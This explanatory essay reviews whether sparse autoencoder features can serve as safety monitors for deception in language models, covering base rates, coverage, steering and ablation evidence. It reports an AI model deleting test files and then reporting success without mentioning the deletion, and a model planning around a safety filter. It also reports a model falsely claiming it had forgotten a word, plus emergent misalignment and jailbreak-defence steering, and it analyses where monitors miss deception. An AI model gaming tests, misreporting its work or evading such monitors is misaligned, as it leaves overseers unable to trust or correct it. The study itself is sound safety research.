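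Sharding of this kind doesn't seem to be common among features with similar decoder directions. In a separate set of SAEs, 2.6% to 3.8% of such pairs, depending on L0, also had clearly different encoders and rarely fired together. The researchers then gave a language model contexts from pairs that fired separately, without the selection criteria. It consistently judged 15.8% of the pairs to be two branches of one concept, such as "they" and "he or she". For about half, it had too little evidence to judge.

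Feature splitting can also mislead researchers who select features by how they fire. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that split features can steer about equally well even if some respond much less to the texts used for selection. They replaced some lower-ranked features with ones whose decoder directions were similar to those of the top choices. Steering success rose in all 24 comparisons of model, task and selection method, but typically by only about one percentage point. This supports the argument indirectly, since the main comparisons involve steering large groups of features and don't isolate the effect of each split feature.

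### Where the meaning lies

These disagreements leave open what a feature's meaning is. One view is that a feature means whatever triggers it, which suits an overseer who only wants to read the model. Huang and colleagues draw on an older distinction between information that a network *encodes* and information that it *uses*. Knowing what triggers a feature can establish only that the network encodes the information. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen similarly suggest that a label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may describe when the feature fires rather than what it controls.

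Zhang and Wang instead argue that a feature's decoder specifies its concept, while its encoder determines when it fires. They don't expect the encoder direction to match the concept, because most activations in a language model point in roughly the same direction. An encoder close to that direction would fire on almost everything, so training for sparsity pushes encoders away from it. On this account, the two features for determiners would represent nearly the same concept but fire on different inputs.

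Effects can be too coarse to define a concept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), triggers and effects agree well. The researchers edited a car's camera images by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and found the features that responded most. Those that became more active after an edit generally also made the car brake harder when the researchers raised them directly. But if effects alone defined meaning, a feature for red lights and a feature for pedestrians could both just mean "brake", and a feature that mixed the two would pass the same test.

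Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a feature's concept depends on both its triggers and its effects. On this view, the "trade war" feature works like a rule that makes words about war more likely in text about business. A difference between trigger and effect doesn't indicate a second meaning, so a feature that fires on "New" and promotes "York" would have one meaning. This is the most convincing of the three views for explaining what the model does, because a network's later layers respond to a feature only after its encoder has activated it. But it doesn't solve the problem of lists, since a rule could also combine several unrelated triggers with several unrelated effects.

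It also assumes that a feature has a stable effect to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many different contexts and compared how the output of Gemma-2-2B changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied in only a few ways. Features involved in copying or in following a rule given in the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

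Some of this scatter is unavoidable, because a feature that helps the model copy a word will promote a different word in every prompt. The comparison is also uneven. It covers thousands of features for facts but only four or five per SAE for copying, and the researchers selected the two groups by different methods. Still, a feature that always helps the model repeat whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared would have a single function, though neither a list of the words that trigger the feature nor a list of the words it promotes would reveal that function.

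## What evidence a safety claim about a feature needs

A feature that helps the model copy earlier words might be essential for explaining the model and useless as an alarm. The evidence a feature needs therefore depends on what someone claims about it. Safety claims come in four kinds:

- **Detection:** when this feature fires, the model is deceiving its user.
- **Mechanism:** this feature produces the deception.
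- **Control:** changing this feature removes the deception and little else.
- **Absence:** this feature did not fire, so the model is not deceiving anyone.

| Claim | Needed | Helpful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Purity, at the rate at which deception really occurs | Coverage; an explanation that suggests hard negatives | Steering; duplicates of the feature |
| Mechanism | Ablation where the behaviour occurs, with matched controls | Steering; evidence about what triggers the feature | Detection score |
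| Control | Effects on the behaviour and on everything else, at the strength used | Comparison with simpler methods | Purity; coverage; explanation scores |
| Absence | Coverage of every kind of case that matters | Purity, which makes a low threshold affordable | Strongest examples; upward steering |

### Detection at realistic rates

For a detection claim, the label has to describe what the model is doing, not what the text is about. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features related to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons in Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. They warned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature that fires on every text about lying has perfect purity for the label "about lying", but an alarm based on it would also go off when the model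 summarized a story about lying.

Purity also depends on how common deception is. The feature in the earlier worked example fired on 60 of 100 deceptive texts and on 20 of 9,900 others. Let c be its coverage, a its false-alarm rate (the share of honest texts on which it fires) and p the share of texts that are deceptive. Then

purity = c × p ÷ (c × p + a × (1 − p))

The table keeps c at 0.60 and a at 20/9,900, and changes only p.

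| | 1 in 100 deceptive | 1 in 10,000 deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deceptive texts | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms | 20 | 2,020 |
| Purity | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Deceptive texts among the silent ones | 1 in 248 | 1 in 25,000 |

At the lower rate, 34 of every 35 alarms are false, although the feature itself has not changed. To restore a purity of 0.75, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000. A test with 9,900 honest texts is too small to show a rate that low. Even if the feature fired on none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 3,300 (the 95% upper confidence limit), and its purity in use could be as low as 0.17.

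Steering results are irrelevant to all of these numbers. A feature the model never uses can still be a good detector, and duplicate features do no harm. A second meaning matters only if it appears in the texts the overseer monitors. For example, if a deception feature also fires on stage magic, this will rarely cause a false alarm while an AI agent is doing somebody's accounts.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes using SAE features to flag transcripts during training. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, then flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A second model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.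 People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score.

A threshold like this flags about one transcript in 100, however many are deceptive. If one transcript in 10,000 were deceptive, at most 1% of the flagged transcripts could be. The later filtering therefore makes sense, and an alarm is a reason to read the transcript rather than a finding of deception. Anthropic gives examples of what the alarms found but doesn't report what share of flagged transcripts were deceptive or what share of deceptive transcripts were flagged.

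In another case from the same card, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way round it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model that turns the activations at one token into a written summary, and the summaries suggested that Mythos Preview regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check but not a belief that this was wrong. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. Showing that a rule-breaking feature fired would not be enough to support that statement, since the feature might fire whether or not the model treats the rule as binding.

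### Words or meaning

An alarm is also unreliable if its feature has an abstract label but tracks only certain words. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, look for this by measuring how much of the preceding text influences a feature. They take a passage that ends where the feature fires and calculate how much the feature's activation would change if each token's input vector changed slightly. They square these sensitivities and divide each square by the total to get each token's share of the influence. The feature's *nonlocality* is the entropy of these shares, the same measure that Heap and colleagues used for the spread of a feature's activation over different tokens. It runs from 0 bits, if one token has all the influence, to 7 bits, if all 128 tokens of a typical passage have equal influence. Lin and colleagues average it over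 the 32 passages that activate the feature most. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom, while one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0 bits, equivalent to 32 tokens sharing the influence equally.

The researchers tested the nonlocality measure on 100 features that fire more often when a model reasons step by step than in other text. They inserted the words each feature fires on most into passages that contained no reasoning. Some features fired on the words alone, and others barely fired. In a random pair with one feature of each kind, the one that needed context had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time. Features with higher nonlocality also changed less when a language model paraphrased their texts, but this correlation was only 0.27.

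Nonlocality is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't settle the question for one feature. The two groups' averages differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits, and a feature that only counted the words "secret", "hide" and "lie" on a page could still have high nonlocality. For a "deception" feature, the tests Lin and colleagues used to check their measure would be more direct than the measure itself. An overseer could check for false alarms by adding words typical of deception to honest transcripts, and for misses by rewriting deceptive transcripts without those words.

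A written description cannot replace these tests. Lin and colleagues found that features with almost the same description could have very different nonlocality. They imagine two features for beauty, one that fires on the word and one that fires on a description of a beautiful scene. Two features labelled "deception" could differ in the same way.

### What silence is worth

The last row of the base-rate table gives the chance that a text is deceptive when the feature does not activate. That chance is 1 in 25,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 without any information from the feature, so the lack of activation makes deception only 2.5 times less likely. This factor depends almost entirely on coverage, c, because a lack of activation multiplies the probability by roughly 1 − c. With a coverage of 0.99, it would make deception about 100 times less likely.

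Claiming that deception is absent because a feature didn't fire requires measuring the feature's coverage, the share of deceptive texts on which it fires, for each kind of deception that would matter. The feature's strongest examples can't show its coverage, because it fired on all of them. Average coverage isn't enough, because the misses may be concentrated in one kind of deception. Suppose the feature misses 40 of 100 deceptive texts. If the misses are random, it would miss ten deceptive texts in a row only about once in 10,000 tries. But if all 40 are cases of faked test results in computer code, perhaps because a more specific feature has absorbed them, it would miss every deception by a model that cheats only in code.

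Templeton and colleagues found coverage harder to measure than purity, because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias and a feature may stand for something narrower than its description suggests. As a basic check, they showed that their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. There is no similar ready-made set of texts for testing a feature that is supposed to represent a model deceiving its user.

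If the SAE has no feature for a concept, seeing no feature fire is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. It had 34 million features, of which about 12 million fired in a large sample. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature only if it appeared at least about once in 12 million tokens. By this reasoning, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion working features. Some forms of deception by AI systems may be at least that rare in ordinary text. The SAE could still represent them through combinations of broader features, but an overseer watching for a single feature would miss them.

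Anthropic met this problem in 2026 with Mythos Preview, which had instructions to make failing tests pass without modifying the test files. It deleted one of the files and reported success without mentioning the deletion. According to the activation verbalizer, the model was reasoning on about 10% of the tokens about how a grader would judge it. SAE features for rule-breaking fired during the deletion, but none for awareness of a grader did. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. The verbalizer's output can include invented details, so it doesn't prove that the SAE missed something. But an overseer with only the SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the model was thinking about grading.

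If a model could not deceive without a certain feature, an overseer could also rule out deception by checking that the feature is inactive. But the overseer would first have to show that ablating the feature prevents every form of deception and that the model has no backup mechanism, which is at least as hard as measuring coverage.

### Producing a behaviour

A claim that a feature is part of the mechanism behind a behaviour needs evidence that the feature is active when the behaviour occurs, and that removing it in those cases makes the behaviour less frequent. Steering a feature upward shows only that its direction can produce the behaviour. Templeton and colleagues raised a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its highest observed activation, and the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They point out that this doesn't mean the model would write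 such things in normal operation.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) have come closer to establishing a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied models further trained on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs. These models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

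The team searched an SAE's 2.1 million features for those whose average activation on 44 test questions rose after the bad training, then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, fires on speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models better behaved.

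The rise in activation and the steering effects in both directions support the same conclusion. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o.

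It is less clear that the toxic persona feature is the mechanism. Subtracting a direction is a stronger intervention than ablation and might suppress misalignment that arose in some other way. Different features also produced different kinds of bad behaviour, and none reproduced the whole pattern of any misaligned model. The toxic persona feature, for example, led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. A feature found by examining a misaligned model may also reflect the misalignment without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by extracting its directions before any misaligned model exists, and requires comparison with matched random directions.

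Anthropic used random controls to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its researchers built three directions for an early version of Mythos Preview from pairs of prompts, such as one with an agent that recognizes a test and one without. They subtracted these directions while the model went through simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. They built the control directions from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the awareness directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mostly by cooperating with misuse, but had little effect on deception. The control directions generally had weaker effects than the awareness directions.

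The study has most of what a mechanism claim about a feature needs, although it did not test SAE features. The researchers steered the model about as strongly as they could while keeping strange output negligible, compared the effect with matched controls, and measured several behaviours. The result supports the limited claim that this model's awareness of tests made it behave somewhat better in them.

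Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 includes a broader measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more requires internal evidence that connects the awareness to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5, and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. The objection is sound, because a rating of 6 implies a causal effect, but a judge who reads a transcript and internal measurements can't observe what the model would have done without the awareness.

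### Removing a behaviour and little else

For a control claim, it doesn't matter what the feature means. If an intervention stops the behaviour and does little else, an overseer can use it without understanding why it works. For example, Lin and colleagues examined 25 SAE features that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks. That method compares a harmful request with a disguised version of the same request and keeps the features whose activations differ most.

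Of the 25 features, 21 fired almost exclusively on the first token of the undisguised request, so they seem to mark the beginning of a text rather than recognize harmful intent. Lin and colleagues steered the two groups separately and recorded how often the model resisted 404 harmful requests, both disguised and plain.

| Directions added | Size of push | Disguised requests | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
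| None | 0 | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| The 21 first-token features | 2.04 | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| The other four | 2.40 | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% | 94.3% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

The first-token features accounted for the whole benefit, so the control claim still holds even though the obvious explanation of the mechanism was wrong. The nonlocality score added little here, because a feature that fires on the first token has no earlier text to draw on and must score zero. Checking where the features fire would have shown the same thing.

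The random directions in the table matter more. A random push as large as the one from all 25 features produced 70% of their improvement. For the 21 first-token features, the figure was 30%, so their direction has an effect of its own. Every request in this test was harmful, so the test doesn't show whether the steered model would also refuse harmless ones. A control claim needs a comparison with harmless requests, a measure of selectivity, and tests at more than one strength.

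A feature that reliably detects a behavior can still be a bad way to control it. Mythos Preview has features that activate when the model takes destructive or unauthorized actions. When Anthropic steered with such features, these actions became more likely in some contexts. In others they became less likely, because drawing attention to the transgression led to caution or refusal. Suppressing a "rule-breaking" feature because it activates during rule-breaking could therefore remove something that restrains the model.

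Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, measured the gap between detection and control for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text and tax filing. They asked AI agents to find the best feature for each concept among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, and compared their choices with experts' choices. The detection score ran from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfectly separating the concept from similar and unrelated texts. The steering score, also out of 100, measured how much the feature increased the concept's presence compared with both the unsteered model and steering in a random direction. The best agent scored 92.9 on detection, close to the experts' 98.9. On steering, the best agent score was 31.5, compared with the experts' 57.7.

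Part of the gap may come from how the benchmark defines expert features, since some were public presets for steering. But even these presets scored far lower on steering than on detection. A feature's success at separating texts is therefore weak evidence that it can control what a model writes.

A control claim should also include a comparison with simpler remedies. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reduced emergent misalignment by steering, but they also did it by retraining. In a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, retraining on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. An overseer who can retrain the model would need a reason to prefer steering.

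### The laboratories' record

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gave the least evidence for its safety-related features and claimed the least for them. It measured purity for four simple features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For features related to deception and power-seeking, it showed texts from among the 20 strongest examples, with steering results for some features. For instance, raising a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum activation made the model plan, in its private notes, to lie to the user. The paper said that many features might be useful for safety, but that it had not shown any to be useful in practice.

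They also said their results might be misleading if feature splitting was messy or if a feature's effects differed from what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of either problem for these features, but later studies of other models found both.

The OpenAI team also made a detection claim, but about whole models rather than single texts. In their study, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had ranked the features by their average rise in nine of those misaligned models. But a single misaligned model was enough to bring the most relevant features to the top, so the result doesn't depend on having all nine.

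The team acknowledged that the conditions were favourable. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a language model could grade it easily, and the extra training was brief and narrow. An overseer looking for an unknown problem after months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

| Claim | Measures reported | Measures missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Strong examples; steering | Purity and coverage for these features |
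| Toxic persona in GPT-4o (2025) | Rise after bad training; steering both ways; separation of models | Ablation; false-alarm rate on new kinds of training |
| Alarms in Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Flagged transcripts, after filtering and review | Purity; coverage |
| Evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Steering with controls; several behaviours | Repetition on the final version of the model |
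| Evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | A judge's ratings of internal evidence | Effect on behaviour, according to cheema |

None of these documents gives the coverage that an absence claim would need.

### Which evidence should come first

Ronge and colleagues would begin with causal tests. They argue that safety work should focus less on interpreting a model's internals and more on reliably predicting and controlling its output. Under their working definition, a unit represents a concept only if it fires on instances of the concept and changing the unit changes the concept's role in the output. They also argue that in safety-critical settings, even a few easily found shortcomings are cause for concern.

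Claims about mechanism and control clearly need causal evidence. The argument for requiring it for detection too is that a feature the model doesn't use might stop tracking the behaviour in a new situation, just as two copies of a feature may agree only on familiar inputs. Testing the feature on unfamiliar data addresses that worry more directly than steering does. A feature with a causal effect can also be a poor detector. The first-token features, for example, strongly affect jailbreaks but don't detect them.

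Others would begin with labels and probes whenever the concept is known. If an overseer has reliable examples of deception, they can train a probe on them and measure its purity and coverage, without relying on an SAE to contain the right feature. In DeepMind's results on harmful intent, an ordinary probe beat every SAE feature, which supports this approach.

The main difficulty is getting the examples. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from artificial prompts that did or didn't describe the situation as a test. The probe was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer's. Such a probe may detect that a prompt announces a test rather than that the model suspects one.

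With very few examples, SAE features may even have an advantage. In several case studies, Templeton and colleagues subtracted the activations on their negative prompts from those on their positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where SAE features had worked. They caution that the comparison covers only tiny sets of examples. Labels should still come first when they are trustworthy, but an SAE can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to label. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so, and a feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. Increasing that feature's activation made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget.

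A third view is that any signal that predicts trouble is useful, however impure. The base-rate example gives this view some support, despite a purity of only 0.03. An overseer who reads the 2,080 flagged texts finds 60 deceptive ones, while finding 60 at random would require reading about 600,000. Whether the alarm is worth having depends on the effort of reading about 35 texts for each deceptive one found, not on whether the feature has one meaning.

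Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at higher shares of bad data, 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive than before.

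The team sees this rise as a possible early warning. It is one for someone checking the training data, but it may be a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the model trained on 5% bad data is misaligned. In either case it is a good reason to investigate, and an overseer can act on it without first proving that the feature stands for a persona. But an overseer can't treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. In the worked example, someone who reads only the flagged texts will never see 40 of the 100 deceptive ones.
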